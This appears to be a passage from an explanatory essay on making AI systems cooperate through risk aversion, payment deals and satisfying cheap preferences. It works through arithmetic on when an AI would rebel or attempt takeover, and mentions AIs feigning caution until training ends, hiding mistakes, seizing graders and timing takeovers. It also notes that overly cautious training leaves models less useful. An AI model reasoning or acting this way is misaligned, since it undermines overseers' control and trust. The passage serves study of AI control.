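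This argument works only if the AI can still use its payment during the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, including the people the clinic agent had saved with its payment, the agent would rebel. Forethought acknowledges a related difficulty with instructions. An AI that is 90 per cent sure of having a usable payment in a catastrophe will follow an instruction that makes the catastrophe up to ten times as likely. If the original risk is tiny, some useful instructions could multiply it by more than a thousand, and the AI would refuse them unless it was more than 99.9 per cent sure of having a usable payment. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of caution with a goal of maximising welfare, which is roughly what the clinic agent has.

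Their proposal is better suited to an AI that follows instructions and is cautious only about resources under its own control. Hedge fund traders are mostly cautious with their own money, but companies pay them in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. An AI could similarly be cautious about its own pay while counting every patient equally when planning for the clinic. This separation fails if the AI spends its pay on saving lives and each dollar saves the same number, because its caution about money would then also apply to lives.

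### Training models to be cautious

Developers have already made language models more cautious, partly by accident. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 per cent fall in its appetite for risk. They warn that this caution can lead models to avoid worthwhile risks.

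A model's cautious answer is weak evidence that its utility function is bounded. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests 28 models on the St Petersburg game, which people will pay only a small amount to play. It warns that a model may make a similarly low bid in the standard game but behave quite differently when the set-up changes. Such a model might also change its behaviour if told that the stakes were larger.

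Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the exponential kind of caution as part of a model's character. They wrote descriptions such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in the prompt. The training questions were open-ended, but in the tests the models had to choose between gambles. In one test, the cautious choice was an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 over a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if the chosen gamble failed.

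The method worked about as well on these menus as training on them directly. When the researchers changed the format, such as by hiding the decision inside a longer task, the best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the menus. On two Gemma models, however, training on the menus worked as well or better. The caution transferred clearly to decisions about computing time but less strongly to decisions about saving lives, so a clinic agent trained mainly on money might not apply it to patients.

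The training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, which could be a drawback in an agent that has to order supplies months ahead. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution. Excessive caution can make an AI less safe as well as less useful, because a far too cautious AI might choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

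Nobody knows whether any of this would hold if an AI had a real chance to take control, since nobody can safely offer it one in training. An AI that already wanted power might also pretend to be cautious until training ended. Thornley and MacAskill are guardedly optimistic because the AI needn't follow the formula exactly, as long as it prefers a modest but likely payment to a less likely takeover.

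Some critics worry that cautious AIs would delay a takeover until it was almost sure to succeed, depriving people of the warning that an early failed attempt would give. Forethought answers in its newsletter that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. But the public might take a failed takeover more seriously than evidence that an AI was paid to provide. Paying AIs to do good safety research is also difficult, because developers can reward only the quality they can recognise. Thornley and MacAskill suggest detailed audits and delaying payment until people can judge the work.

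### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers could also find out what an AI already wants and give it whatever takes few resources to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can get food honestly. Similarly, if an AI wanted high scores from a grader, developers could promise it a high score for every task in which they didn't catch it undermining their control. It would then have little to gain from hiding mistakes or seizing the grader. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, says they don't depend on whether AIs have inner experiences, as long as AIs respond to incentives.

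Developers would look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. The AI should then cooperate unless its chance of taking over is greater than 0.99 times the probability it assigns to developers continuing to pay. But developers may find it hard to learn what the AI wants. In two trials, the model Claude Opus 4.6 reluctantly chose a charity donation in one and refused both options in the other, and it generally denied having preferences of its own.

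Redwood Research accepts that a satisfied AI might try less hard, which developers could test for and perhaps correct with a little more training. A more serious risk is that easily satisfied desires are keeping the AI from acting on dangerous ones. If an AI acts mostly on a desire for high scores and slightly on a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves the desire for power as its main motive, although the AI would still risk losing its payments if it misbehaved.

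In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, If Anyone Builds It objects that a single open-ended preference makes an agent's whole set of preferences impossible to satisfy. People, for example, can get enough oxygen, but they would still take an easy opportunity to improve the world. The clinic agent became reckless for the same mathematical reason when it gave a linear goal even a tiny weight.

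Whether the open-ended preference leads the AI to rebel depends on how much satisfying it is worth compared with the payment. Suppose full payment has a utility of 1, and a takeover would bring the same benefit plus 10^(−30) for each extra life the AI could then create. The AI is 90 per cent sure of being paid and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over. If the universe has room for 10^29 more lives, rebelling is worth 0.55 and cooperating 0.9, so the AI cooperates. If it learns that there is room for 10^31, rebelling is worth 5.5, and it would rebel even if its chance of success were only 9 per cent. An AI that valued its share of the universe instead of the number of lives would make the same choice in both cases.

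*If Anyone Builds It* is right that satisfying most of an AI's wants doesn't guarantee safety, but an AI with an open-ended want can still cooperate if that want has a small enough weight in its utility function. Cooperation is least secure when the value the AI places on satisfying that want depends on absolute amounts and its estimate of what it could gain is still growing.

### Duties lost to noise or rounding

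Noise and rounding can make an agent with almost any goal look careless, because the fault is in how it calculates or chooses. In the earlier softmax example, rescaling the returns cut the agent's chance of placing an order from 99.3 to 50.1 per cent. If a clinic needs twenty separate orders, the chance that the agent places all of them falls from 87 per cent to about one in a million.

This is the least sinister of the four failures. The agent isn't hiding anything or trying to gain power, and nurses would soon notice the empty shelves. The failure is also unlikely in a language model that never calculates a total utility. The danger is greater when the agent neglects a duty that nobody notices from day to day, such as checking a backup or recording an action for auditors. It would skip such duties at random but carry out its largest projects as reliably as ever, so its overall results could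 look excellent.

Designers can prevent much of the rounding error by having the agent calculate differences before totals, and they can turn off the randomness once training is over. They can also give routine duties to an ordinary program instead of leaving them to the agent's judgement. For example, the program can place the standing orders every week and ask a person before it cancels one. Before deployment, the designers could repeat the agent's routine tests with a much larger background in its world model and check whether its choices change.

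### When wide concerns leave people unharmed

An agent can care about the whole universe without endangering people its actions can't reach. Alex Turner's forum post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe split into two halves that can't influence each other, with people in one and a powerful AI in the other. The AI's utility is the sum of a value for each half, so whatever happens to the people adds the same constant to the utility of every option it has. It therefore has no reason to kill them or seek power over them, even if its goal is badly wrong.

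The goal still matters for the other half, which the AI will probably waste and where it could in principle create and harm people. One commenter objected that the stakes are lower only for people who don't care about the right half. Turner replied that an AI that can't kill you is less dangerous than one that can. Another commenter noted that the barrier would also stop people from correcting the AI, which rules out many promising ways of aligning it.

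The example also assumes that the AI considers only what its actions cause. Under some other decision theories, it might commit itself to harming whatever people value unless they had given it the goal it wanted, hoping they would have predicted this. The assumption that the AI adds the utilities of the two halves matters less to people's safety. If the AI applied u to the total number of lives instead, the people on the left could change how much risk it took on the right, but the AI still couldn't affect them.

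Real AI systems are useful because they can affect people, so developers can't rely on a barrier like this. They can still restrict what a particular system can do. A clinic agent that values every life in the universe but can only order supplies is less dangerous than one that cares about its own 2,000 patients and controls the country's medicines.
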